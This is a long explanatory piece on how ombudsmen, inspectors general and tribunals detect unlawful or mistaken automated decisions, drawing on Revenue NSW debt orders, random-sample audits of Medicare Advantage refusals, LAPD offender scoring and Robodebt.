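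People complained to the NSW Ombudsman about hardship. Some found at the checkout that they could not pay for their groceries, and others could not buy a ticket home. Some had only welfare payments in their accounts. Agency staff had told some to borrow from their families. Many accepted that they owed the fine. According to the Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021), neither the complainants nor the Ombudsman's staff knew at first that software was involved. "These people were not complaining to us about the use of automation," the Ombudsman, Paul Miller, said in remarks quoted by Information Age.

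The office first dealt with the problem people had brought to it. By mid-2014 it had asked Revenue NSW to leave a minimum amount in each account, and in March 2016 it opened a formal investigation into hardship. That August, Revenue NSW began telling banks to leave at least $447.70. It also stopped adding a $65 charge every time it sent an order for the same debt. In September 2018 it introduced a machine-learning model to identify people likely to be vulnerable and exclude them. The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) gives the yearly number of complaints the office could act on.

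| Financial year | Complaints | Orders and changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 38 | Staff issue orders by hand |
| 2013–14 | 90 | Electronic orders expand |
| 2014–15 | 220 | Electronic orders continue to expand |
| 2015–16 | 214 | Full automation starts in January 2016 |
| 2016–17 | 118 | Protected minimum starts in August 2016 |
| 2017–18 | 96 | 1,517,748 orders |
| 2018–19 | 40 | More than 1.6 million orders; human approval starts in March 2019 |

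The Ombudsman later found that the system had been unlawful from January 2016 to March 2019. Complaints peaked before that period and fell for most of it, to about one for every 40,000 orders by 2018–19. They rose and fell with the hardship that the orders caused. Changes to the system reduced that hardship for many debtors but did not make the orders lawful. An official who judged the system by its complaints would therefore have thought it was improving while it remained unlawful.

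### The legal question

While investigating hardship, the Ombudsman's staff learned how much of the process was automatic. In December 2018 the office formally suggested that Revenue NSW get outside legal advice on whether the law allowed that much automation. The agency instead added a step in which an official approved each night's orders.

In May 2019 the previous Ombudsman closed the investigation. Complaints had dropped, and Revenue NSW had accepted most of the office's suggestions and promised to check its system against federal guidance on automated decisions, which was then being revised. When the office followed up in November, the new guidance had not appeared and Revenue NSW had not sought legal advice from inside or outside the government. The agency thought the human approval step had made advice unnecessary.

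The office decided to get its own legal advice. It agreed on a statement of facts with Revenue NSW, to prevent later argument about how the system worked, and sent it to two barristers with a list of questions. They replied in October 2020.

The state's Fines Act allows the Commissioner of Fines Administration, who heads Revenue NSW, to make an order "only if satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement against the debtor. The Commissioner can delegate the decision to another official. The barristers reasoned that being satisfied is a state of mind, so a person has to reach it. Until March 2019, no one did. On that reasoning, the orders would have been unlawful even if the software had applied the right criteria every time and every debtor had owed the money. A debtor could therefore have checked every detail of their own case without finding the fault.

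The barristers also doubted that the new approval step had solved the problem. An official received one summary covering thousands of debtors, with a traffic light for each criterion, and approved the whole batch of orders if the lights were green. The lights were almost always green because the software had already used the same criteria to choose the debtors. An official who approved the orders only because the lights were green was not making a decision.

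The Ombudsman published the barristers' opinion in November 2021, in a wider report on automation in government, but had not yet made a formal finding. Revenue NSW changed the approval form twice, with advice from government lawyers. One of the barristers, working with a new colleague, thought the process still did not comply, and in June 2023 Miller opened a second investigation. The agency then obtained an opinion from the state's Solicitor General, who concluded that the latest version was lawful.

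The two sides disagreed partly about how much an official had to consider. The barristers thought the official had to choose between taking money from an account, seizing property and placing a charge on land. The Solicitor General disagreed, partly because officials had so many decisions to make. Miller accepted the Solicitor General's opinion, since no court had ruled on the question. But he warned that it would be circular to interpret the law in light of a volume of decisions that only automation had made possible. The software behind that volume did not exist when parliament passed the Act in 1996.

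Miller's April 2024 report found that the system was contrary to law from January 2016 to March 2019. It found that the system's use from March 2019 to March 2022 was "wrong", a lesser finding, because the form did not give officials a clear and complete basis for their decisions or properly record how they had made them. Miller did not find those later orders unlawful. Revenue NSW insisted that its officials had made real decisions, and he had no direct evidence against this, such as testimony from the officials. He made no adverse finding about the system after March 2022. The NSW Government announced that Revenue NSW would carry out all his recommendations.

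The second investigation also revealed that between 2018 and 2020 Revenue NSW had used the same system to collect other debts to the state, such as unpaid ambulance bills, under a different Act. Miller found that this use, too, had been unlawful for the first year. His staff discovered it because they were already examining the software, much as the earlier inquiry into hardship had led them to the automation.

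Nobody else was likely to have settled the matter. Miller thought a legal challenge was quite unlikely in practice, because a debtor who won in court might have recovered the money but would still have owed the fine. The agency itself could have raised the question at the start. Federal guidance had told agencies since 2007 to involve lawyers when automating decisions, and had warned that software should not make discretionary decisions by itself. The Ombudsman's office did not get an answer until almost five years after full automation began, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman had left the same kind of question unresolved in its 2017 inquiry into Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

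The Merit Protection Commissioner had to review dozens of promotions before a pattern appeared. A single order would have been enough to reveal the legal fault in the debt system, if someone had an accurate description of how the software produced it. Finding such a fault by reading the rules takes little effort, but this method would not show that a test selects the wrong people. The Ombudsman's investigation also did not cover the design or use of the system's machine learning model, so the office has not examined the model's errors. Revenue NSW reported that the model was 96% accurate at identifying people whom its own staff would have considered vulnerable.

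### Finding out which systems exist

The Ombudsman's office had learned about the debt system's automation more or less by accident, and it had no list of other systems to check. State agencies in New South Wales had no specific duty to tell the public, or the people whose cases they decided, that they used automation. The office therefore commissioned university researchers to survey state bodies and local councils.

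The NSW Ombudsman's *Compendium of ADM systems* (2024) lists 275 automated systems in use or planned. The Ombudsman confirmed to a parliamentary committee on AI that this is the number of systems, not the number of public bodies using them. Weatherall, Henman and colleagues (2024) report the survey behind most of that total in *Automated Decision-Making in NSW*. They contacted 206 state departments and agencies, of which 77 answered and 46 reported a total of 136 systems. Of the state's 128 councils, 35 answered and 14 reported a total of 77 systems. The survey had found 213 systems by October 2023, and agencies reported the other 62 to the Ombudsman afterwards.

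About two-thirds of the bodies the researchers contacted did not answer, so the true number of systems is probably higher. Cyber Daily's *NSW public sector using or developing over 275 ADM and AI tools* (2024) mentions a further 702 potential systems. The researchers also searched websites, annual reports and purchasing records, which can suggest that a body uses a system but cannot confirm it.

The NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024) explains that the office made its survey voluntary, and used none of its powers to compel answers, because it wanted to help agencies improve and was not investigating them. The researchers had few ways to check the agencies' answers. Some officials worried that even naming a system could create a security risk. Others would have struggled to answer fully because few departments had a single unit that knew about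 all their systems.

Agencies also sometimes assumed that a system did not count as automated if a person took part in the decision. The researchers asked about partly automated systems as well, which was sensible given the traffic lights at Revenue NSW. The systems they found range from routine tools to one that helps classify prison inmates, but they did not test whether any of these worked properly or complied with the law. If such a list had included the debt system in 2016, the Ombudsman could have sent the same questions to the same barristers four years earlier, although the entry itself would not have shown that the system was unlawful.

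## Measuring errors by random sample

An office that knows a system exists can check the system's decisions without waiting for a complaint. It takes a random sample of decisions, has experts decide each one again, and uses the results to estimate how many of the system's decisions were wrong overall. This audit can reveal errors that the people affected have not noticed, including errors in their favour, such as the uncharged tax penalties.

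### How the method works

The auditors first define the population by specifying which decisions it covers, who made them and over what period. This definition limits what they can find, because a sample drawn only from refused applications cannot include one that the system wrongly approved. They also need a complete list to draw from, because a decision missing from the list cannot be selected.

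Auditors then draw a sample in which every decision on the list must have a known, though not necessarily equal, chance of selection. If they picked disputed cases, expensive cases or easily retrieved files instead, they might find far more or far fewer errors than usual, and could not tell which.

Next, experts decide each case again under the rules that applied at the time. Like the Australian promotion committees, they don't need to know how the software works.

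Finally, the auditors count the wrong decisions and calculate a margin of error. For a simple random sample of n cases in which a share p is wrong, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If 60 decisions out of 600 are wrong, the estimate is 10%, plus or minus 2.4 percentage points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The size of the population hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 600 cases give about the same margin for 50 million decisions as for 50,000. Auditors can therefore check a very large system at low cost.

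### How many cases it takes

If 1% of decisions are wrong, each case in the sample has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all of 600 cases are right is 0.99^600, or about 0.2%, so the auditors have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one error. On average they would find six. The five complaints in the earlier worked example could not yield an error rate, but six errors in a random sample of 600 imply one between about 0.4% and 2.2%. (The formula above is unreliable for counts this small, so this range comes from an exact method.)

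A sample with no errors also lets auditors put an upper limit on the error rate. They solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 to find the rate p at which a sample of n cases would contain no errors 5% of the time. For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. If 600 cases contain no errors, the auditors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%, or 500 wrong decisions in 100,000.

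The same arithmetic shows how quickly the method weakens as failures become rarer.

| True error rate | Chance that 600 cases include an error | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.8% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6% | about 300,000 |

A system that makes a million decisions a month and fails once in 100,000 will fail about ten times a month. Auditors who checked 600 of those decisions would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Missing them may be acceptable if each failure delays a small payment, but a clean sample of 600 is little comfort if each one could kill somebody.

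Expert reviewers make mistakes too, and when the system's errors are rare, the reviewers' mistakes can outnumber them. If reviewers wrongly fault one correct decision in 100, then in a sample of 600 with six real errors they would also report about six false errors, and the estimated error rate would be double the true one. In 300,000 cases with three real errors, they would report about 3,000 false ones. Second opinions reduce the number of false errors but add to the cost.

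Auditors can find a rare fault with a smaller sample if they have some idea where it lies. Suppose one decision in 100,000 is wrong, and all the errors affect people whose names contain an accent, who account for one decision in 1,000. Within that group, one decision in 100 is wrong, so a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including an error. But somebody first has to suspect that accents matter, perhaps because of a complaint, a description of the software or an earlier audit.

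### Refused care in Medicare Advantage

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has used random samples to check Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older people. The government pays an insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer keeps more money if it refuses care. Insurers must cover whatever original Medicare covers, but they can require prior authorisation, which means they won't pay for a treatment unless they approve it in advance.

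The office already had grounds for suspicion, because it had reported in 2018 that insurers overturned about 75% of the refusals that patients and providers appealed in 2014–16. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, was also auditing samples of refusals each year but did not calculate an error rate from them.

HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) measured the error rate in a random sample of refusals. The auditors asked 15 of the largest insurers, which covered nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage members, to list every refusal they had issued from 1 to 7 June 2019. From the 282,830 refusals listed, they drew 250 refusals of prior authorisation and 250 refusals to pay for care already provided. They then excluded 70 ineligible cases, such as duplicate bills and requests for extras like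 gym membership, which left 247 prior authorisation refusals and 183 payment refusals.

The auditors sampled a smaller share of cases from the insurers with the most refusals, to avoid burdening them, and gave each of those cases more weight. Each sampled prior authorisation case stood for about 104 refusals at the two insurers with the most such refusals, and about 21 at the nine with the fewest. Unequal weights tend to make the margins of error wider than the simple formula gives.

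Specialists in Medicare's coverage and billing rules checked every case. In 162 of the 430, a doctor also read the medical records to judge whether the patient needed the service. If the doctor thought the service was necessary, or wanted to consult colleagues, a panel of three doctors discussed the case. The case counted against the insurer only if the panel agreed that the service was necessary, whereas a single doctor could decide in the insurer's favour. The auditors therefore checked findings against insurers more thoroughly than findings in their favour, which probably made the estimate for prior authorisation cautious.

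| Refusals, 1–7 June 2019 | Prior authorisation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 247 | 183 |
| Estimated eligible refusals | 12,273 | 160,378 |
| Share that met the rules | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.9%–19.3% | 11.7%–26.8% |
| Estimated number that met the rules | 1,631 | 28,949 |
| Share that met the rules and that insurers reversed within three months | 2.8% | 6.3% |

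If every week of 2019 had been like that one, the 15 insurers would have refused about 85,000 requests for covered care that year. But the week was not chosen at random, and the confidence interval does not account for differences between weeks.

Insurers had reversed only about one in five of their refusals of prior authorisation requests that met the rules. Most reversals followed an appeal, and insurers reversed every such refusal in the sample that a patient or provider appealed. Without the audit, most of the remaining refusals would have looked correct.

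AHIP, the insurers' trade group, objected to the impression the study gave. It pointed out, ThinkAdvisor reported, that insurers had approved 95% of prior authorisation requests in 2018 and that the reviewers had faulted just 33 of the 247 refusals. Neither point contradicts the estimate, since 33 out of 247 is 13.4% and the 95% approval rate covers all requests, not just refusals. If insurers refuse 5% of requests and 13% of those refusals are wrong, they wrongly refuse roughly one request in 150. That may be tolerable for the programme as a whole, but auditors who had drawn 250 cases from all requests would have found only about 12 refusals, one or two of them wrong, and so would have learned almost nothing about refusals.

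AHIP also blamed unclear guidance from CMS, which runs Medicare, and the study partly supports this. In many of the refusals that the auditors faulted, the insurer had applied its own clinical criteria, which are not in Medicare's rules. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who could not walk safely with a cane. Its criteria allowed one such device every five years, and the patient already had a cane. Other insurers required an X-ray before a more advanced scan. CMS permits extra criteria that don't contradict its own, but its guidance was too vague for the auditors to tell whether CMS would have allowed each of these refusals. The 13% is therefore the share of refusals that original Medicare would probably have approved, which may be larger than the share that broke the rules for insurers.

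The second common cause was that insurers demanded unnecessary documents. One insurer refused to cover a drug, saying it lacked records of the patient's previous use, although the provider had sent them with the request.

### Software faults in the sample

Most of the wrongly refused payments came from staff errors, such as overlooking a document, or from badly programmed software. One insurer's system should have sent bills from providers with several taxpayer numbers to staff, who would pick the right one. Because of a programming mistake, the system selected the wrong number itself and treated a provider in the insurer's network as out of network. The insurer therefore refused to pay $108 for physical therapy. It noticed the fault only when HHS OIG asked for the file, and it told the auditors that 163 other bills might be affected.

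The insurer found this error first, but it was checking the file because of a random draw. A provider exposed a similar fault without auditors' help after another insurer's software misread the dates of an approval for radiation therapy and refused the bill. The provider disputed the refusal with a screenshot of the approval. An audit may not be needed when someone can see the error and has the evidence.

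Finding the taxpayer-number fault took some luck. If all 164 bills had fallen in the sampled week, the chance of drawing at least one would have been about 7% at the insurer with the most payment refusals and at most about 70% at one of the smallest. The chance was lower if the bills were spread over a longer period. A sample of this size can measure a common problem, but it will reveal only some of the individual faults behind it.

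The audit also found too few wrong refusals to estimate how often each cause occurred, and its results can't show what share came from software. It covered staff decisions, fixed clinical criteria and ordinary billing programs, but no machine learning.

Nearly three years passed between the refusals and the report, and an insurer could have replaced the software in that time. CMS agreed to clarify its guidance on clinical criteria, update its audits and direct insurers to look for weaknesses in their reviews and systems. HHS OIG lists all three recommendations as implemented, the last in July 2025.

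### What appeals leave unknown

In June 2026 the same office published a study that counted refusals but did not reassess any of them. The study grew out of a request from care providers. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* explains that the association and its partners asked for a closer look at care after a hospital stay because combined figures for all services did not match their members' experience. Organised interests had raised an alarm, much as McCubbins and Schwartz expected.

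HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests to enter skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after illness, injury or surgery. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of these requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 95% of those. A MedPage Today article, reposted as Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), gives the counts as about 109,400 requests, 13,500 refusals, 2,445 appeals and 2,313 reversals.

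UnitedHealth Group, the largest company involved, received 42% of the appeals and overturned its original decision in 99.7% of them. Those figures imply that the other 18 insurers did so in about 91% of theirs, so UnitedHealth alone does not account for the overall result.

The 95% figure covers only the refusals that were appealed, so it doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong. Nobody appealed about 11,055 of them, and we don't know how many of those the insurers would have overturned. If they would have upheld every one, appeals would overturn 2,313 of the 13,500 refusals, or 17%. If they would have overturned every one, only the 132 refusals that survived an appeal would stand, and the share would be 99%. The true share could be anywhere in between.

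The range is almost as wide for inpatient rehabilitation and long-term hospital care, which are more expensive. The rates in this table come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the last column is calculated from them.

| Type of facility | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals overturned | Share of all refusals that appeals would overturn |
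|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17%–99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13%–82% |
| Long-term hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13%–77% |

More appeals would narrow these ranges, but waiting for them is slow and the office can't control who appeals. People with strong cases probably appeal more often, which would put the true share for nursing facilities below 95%. But the patients in greatest need may be the least able to fight a refusal. The health policy researcher Miranda Yaver notes in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) that older people with cognitive decline may find this especially hard.

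A random sample of the unappealed refusals would remove most of this uncertainty. If reviewers drew 400 of the 11,055 and decided, by the standard insurers apply on appeal, that 30% should be overturned, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. Adding the known reversals would give an estimate of about 42% for all 13,500 refusals, with a range of roughly 38% to 45%, which is about seven points wide instead of 82.

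### When an overturned refusal was not a mistake

An insurer may overturn a refusal because it has received new information. Connole reports that AHIP, responding to the 2026 study, said reversals often happen when a provider's office sends something missing from the original request. In such cases, the first decision could have been reasonable on the evidence available, even though the patient was entitled to the care all along. AHIP also said the study did not separate medical refusals from administrative ones, such as those for missing documents or out-of-network providers.

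KFF suggests another possibility. If an insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and if that reviewer disagrees, the insurer's public quality rating suffers. An insurer that expects few appeals might prefer to grant them all. The 95% would then reflect the insurer's wish to avoid outside review more than the merits of the refusals.

These explanations would lower the number of mistaken decisions but not remove the harm to patients. The average delay after a first refusal was five to six days, according to KFF, and patients may have to pay towards the extra days in hospital.

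Reviewers who read the files can tell whether a denial was reversed because new documents arrived or because it was wrong from the start. The 2022 sample included a cancer patient who waited five weeks for a scan while the provider appealed and sent additional information. The doctors on the panel found that the original request had contained enough evidence to approve the scan. An outsider who saw only the reversal might have blamed the provider for an incomplete request.

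Yaver proposed making insurers record a reason for every reversal, which would help with the appealed cases. The inspector general is preparing another sample for the cases that were not appealed. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations’ Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* (2024) lists a review of medical records, announced in May 2026, that will estimate how many refusals of post-hospital care met Medicare's rules. The office expects to complete the series in fiscal year 2028, about four years after the refusals it has counted so far.

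### naviHealth and its algorithm

Half of the requests for skilled nursing facilities in the 2026 study went through naviHealth, a contractor that UnitedHealth owns and other insurers also use. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed.

naviHealth has a prediction tool called nH Predict, and LeadingAge blames the high overturn rate on its algorithm getting decisions wrong. That goes further than the inspector general did. The office's summary of the study does not mention algorithms. It raises the question of whether contractors receive enough training and oversight.

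UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients and their families, describes it as a support tool that helps staff plan a patient's care. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve requests. Cases they can't approve go to naviHealth's doctors, who number about 122 and are the only ones who can refuse a request.

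A doctor's signature does not show whether the doctor reached an independent judgement or mostly followed a prediction, just as an official's approval of a nightly batch did not show this at Revenue NSW. In a July letter to UnitedHealth's insurance business, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that the subcommittee had documented ways insurers' employees may have felt pressure to follow machine-generated recommendations. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the news site STAT that UnitedHealth's managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. If so, the tool may well have influenced when patients had to leave, although the 2026 figures concern admission.

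The subcommittee also found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after it bought naviHealth. The timing suggests that a change in software may have contributed, but a takeover can also change staff, training and targets.

*Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from the health-industry publication Becker's, reports that naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, higher rates than those of insurers' own staff and other contractors. But naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either kind of facility, according to a sworn statement that the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted in its *Order* (2026) on which documents UnitedHealth must produce. Something other than nH Predict can therefore make naviHealth refuse more requests than its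 peers, though the tool might still add to refusals at nursing facilities.

The court has not decided whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In March it deferred that question and gave the patients' lawyers access to documents about how the tool works, what it was meant to achieve and how the company oversees it, but not to its data, rules or source code. The two sides were still arguing over the pleadings in August, when the patients' lawyers filed *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026).

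A random sample could help answer the question if the files showed what the tool had predicted and whether the reviewer saw it. Auditors could then compare wrong refusals with and without a discouraging prediction. A stronger test would be to hide the prediction from a random half of reviewers and check whether they refused less often. The inspector general has asked CMS to collect the type of service and the contractor for every request. These data would reveal unusual refusal rates much sooner, but not whether software had influenced a decision. The senators asked UnitedHealth directly to name its predictive tools and hand over any complaints about them.

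### Scoring people in Los Angeles

Some systems produce a score or forecast that experts may be unable to check against a correct answer. The inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the city's police, faced this difficulty in *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). One programme it reviewed combined a points system with the judgement of police staff. People received points for such things as gang membership, violent crimes and contacts with police, and officers gave extra attention to those the programme labelled "chronic offenders".

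The inspector general's staff could compare the list with the programme's stated purpose of identifying people likely to be involved in violence, but they could not check whether a person on it would have committed a crime. Using the department's records, they found that 44% of the people labelled chronic offenders had at most one arrest for a violent crime. They also found that officers and analysts had applied the criteria inconsistently. The available data did not let them establish whether a separate programme for forecasting where crimes would occur worked.

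The commission requested the review after residents and campaigners publicly objected to the programmes, rather than as part of routine oversight. The campaigners knew that the police were scoring people but lacked the records to show how poorly many of those people fitted the label. The department ended the chronic offender programme a month after the review came out.

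## What the Australian ombudsman missed: Robodebt and automatic benefit cancellations

The Commonwealth Ombudsman has investigated two automated welfare systems that broke the law, but was not the first to detect either fault. In 2017 it examined Robodebt, a debt-recovery scheme that was still running. Its staff asked whether the law allowed the debts, but the published report left that question out. In 2024 the office learned from a government department that software had been unlawfully cancelling people's benefits for more than two years.

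### How averaging produced false debts

Robodebt was the popular name for the Online Compliance Intervention, which began in 2015 as a pilot to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services paid benefits and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a National Anti-Corruption Commission report on six people involved in the scheme, describes how the software divided a person's annual earnings from tax records by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. The software then compared this average with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight on benefits.

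Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other half. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar the claimant earns above $100 in that fortnight. The person truthfully reports earning nothing while on the benefit and receives the full $500.

| Each fortnight | Working half of the year | Unemployed half of the year |
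|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings ($26,000 ÷ 26) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | – | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | – | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to $5,850, although the person owes nothing.

Before raising a debt, the software prompted the person to explain the difference. Anyone who entered their real earnings for each fortnight got a correct result. Someone who missed the letter, or no longer had payslips from as long ago as 2010–11, could receive a debt calculated from the average. Staff had sometimes used averages before, as a last resort after searching for better information. The software skipped that search and applied averages automatically to people who did not respond.

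Welfare law set most payments by the fortnight. In December 2014, before the scheme began, a lawyer at Social Services advised that the law did not support using averaged annual income in this way. The department's officials told Human Services that doing so would need new legislation. The proposal that went to ministers the following March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The government approved it without changing the law.

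The New Daily (2023) reported that the scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from about 381,000 people.

### What the Ombudsman's staff asked

Robodebt's failure had already been reported when the Ombudsman opened an own-initiative investigation on 11 January 2017. Complaints about averaging had attracted the office's attention by October 2016, and by the end of that year critics were publicly suggesting that the method might be unlawful.

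The Ombudsman's staff had doubts about the law from the beginning. After an early discussion with Human Services, they noted that the department would send them the provision it believed allowed averaging, and that they would ask their own acting counsel how to interpret it. At a meeting with both departments on 16 January, they asked which provisions the scheme used. They also worried that people might not have records going back six years. But a Human Services official who attended told a colleague that the investigation would focus on how the department had implemented the scheme, and that the Ombudsman's staff were comfortable with the policy.

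Human Services sent some legal advice later that month. The Ombudsman's staff noticed that it assumed a person would make each decision and didn't address a fully automated process. On 19 February they asked Social Services what authority there was for averaging, and requested any legal advice it had received on averaging, whether about this scheme or earlier.

Social Services had by then obtained a new legal opinion. Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary responsible for welfare policy, had asked for it in January, after Human Services told her that it was using averages as a last resort. The lawyer who wrote it later recalled being told that the department needed a legal justification. The written question was whether officials could lawfully average someone's income when they didn't know when the person had earned it. The lawyer, who had not been asked to examine the system that was sending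 out the debts, answered yes but warned that she was advising "on a general basis", without knowing the source of the information or the period it covered.

### What Social Services withheld

The same lawyer found the 2014 advice and told the officials preparing the reply that the Ombudsman's request covered it. Her manager agreed. The officials at first wanted to send only the 2017 opinion, then changed their minds and drafted a reply that included both. But the reply that Wilson cleared on 23 February contained only the 2017 opinion.

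The Ombudsman's investigator wrote again the next day. Human Services had already given her a February 2015 briefing to ministers, which mentioned Social Services' advice that legislation would be needed. She asked for that advice, which Social Services had left out, and for any related notes.

On 1 March Social Services sent both opinions and explained why they seemed to disagree. It said that the 2014 advice concerned an earlier version of the scheme, that Human Services had since adjusted the process, and that Social Services had therefore concluded new legislation was no longer needed. Human Services had not made the adjustments. Wilson had the draft for almost three hours before approving it, and asked only that "smoothing" be changed to "apportioning".

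The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, examined why the Ombudsman and other checks had not stopped the scheme. In a sealed chapter that became public in 2026, it referred Wilson and five others to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, as Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reported.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Wilson "intentionally misled or attempted to mislead" the Ombudsman by leaving out the 2014 advice and approving an explanation she knew to be misleading. It thought her most likely motive was fear of being blamed for letting her department accept the scheme without resolving the legal problem.

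Wilson's lawyers argued that someone planning a cover-up would hardly have started by asking for legal advice. They also said she received hundreds of emails a day and had relied on the staff who drafted the explanation. The Commission answered that she knew more about the events of 2015 than those staff did. It found that her immediate subordinate, who had helped prepare the explanation, had not acted corruptly.

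The Commission made its finding about Wilson on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer her for prosecution because some of the evidence it relied on, including her admissions to its investigators, could not be used in a criminal trial. It also disagreed with the Royal Commission about the meeting on 16 January, where Wilson did not mention the 2014 advice. In its view, the meeting was about how the investigation would proceed, and the Ombudsman's staff could not reasonably have expected departments to produce legal opinions there.

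### How the report took shape

On 30 January, three weeks before asking Social Services for its legal advice, the Ombudsman's office sent Human Services an outline of its report with initial observations and recommendations. Consulting an agency like this can prevent factual errors. The office still does it. In 2025 it gave Services Australia (formerly Human Services) three weeks to comment on a draft about benefit cancellations.

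One Human Services official saw "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". He thought that because the Ombudsman's office was short of time, it might copy and paste wording the department supplied. Another official wanted to remove "problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. He objected even to words like "improve" and "clarify" because they suggested that something was wrong with the system. Senior staff worked on their comments into the early hours of 3 February. Their emails don't show how much of their wording the office accepted.

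The office published its report on 10 April. It said the software could calculate a debt accurately if the person entered their income properly. After examining the system's business rules (the written instructions that programmers turn into code), it also said it was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS [Human Services] at the time" of the decision. By that standard, the false debt of $5,850 in the example above would count as accurate, because the software correctly applied its formula to the information it had. The office had checked the calculations but did not resolve whether the law allowed the formula.

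The Canberra Times reported that a draft of the Ombudsman's report had included text on the scheme's legality, which the published version left out. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, neither commissioned outside legal advice nor recommended that the departments get it. The Royal Commission described this as a failure to "confront a fundamental issue in the investigation". It found that the report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" by being unclear and not commenting on the law.

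Nine years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission wrote in its summary of events that the ombudsman had determined in the 2017 report that the scheme complied with legislation. If investigators who had studied the affair in detail could read the report as clearing the scheme, the public and ministers probably could too. Human Services had paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements, but resumed it after the report and ran it for more than two more years.

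### Tribunal rulings that few people saw

On 8 March 2017, a month before the report came out, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed disputed government decisions, rejected a debt of $7,452 calculated by averaging. The woman said she had not worked for parts of the period. Terry Carney, the law professor and tribunal member who heard the case, decided that averaged tax data might justify asking her questions, but could not establish that she owed anything or how much. The department had to prove the debt rather than leave her to disprove it.

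This debt came from an older manual process that used the same method. Other tribunal members were overturning Robodebt decisions at about the same time. When the third such ruling arrived, one Human Services official wrote that leaving it uncontested would "open up Pandora's box". By 19 April staff were compiling a list of ten rulings and had summarised one as suggesting that averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act.

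Human Services accepted its losses in these cases. The lawyer who reviewed Carney's ruling recommended against an appeal and recorded that the case involved no error of law and no important legal or policy principle. According to a later internal summary, the tribunal's second level "would not decide differently". The department's lawyers seem to have expected to lose an appeal, but the department kept using averages for everyone else.

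The tribunal published its second-level welfare rulings but not its first-level ones. By not appealing, Human Services avoided a public decision, whether or not it meant to. The person who had challenged the debt could win, but other people with the same kind of debt had no published ruling to cite. Carney applied similar reasoning in another case that September, and the department still did not change its practice.

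### How much the deception explains

Wilson's false explanation made the Ombudsman's task harder because it gave an innocent reason for two legal opinions that otherwise conflicted. Without that explanation, the office would have had one opinion that averaging was unlawful and a later one that avoided describing the scheme, and it might have been more reluctant to leave out the question of lawfulness.

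The office still had enough material to keep asking questions. By 1 March it had both opinions, and the ministerial briefing said that legislation would be needed. Human Services had told it in January that the method of raising debts had not changed, which gave the office reason to ask what adjustment Social Services meant. It could have asked both departments to describe the change and supply a document recording it. It could also have requested the instructions given to the lawyer in 2014, which would have shown whether she was advising on a different scheme. The Royal Commission found that Social Services had deliberately withheld these instructions.

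The Ombudsman's requests to Social Services had also been informal. The department's lawyer had reminded colleagues that the Ombudsman could issue a formal notice instead, which would leave the department very few grounds for withholding anything.

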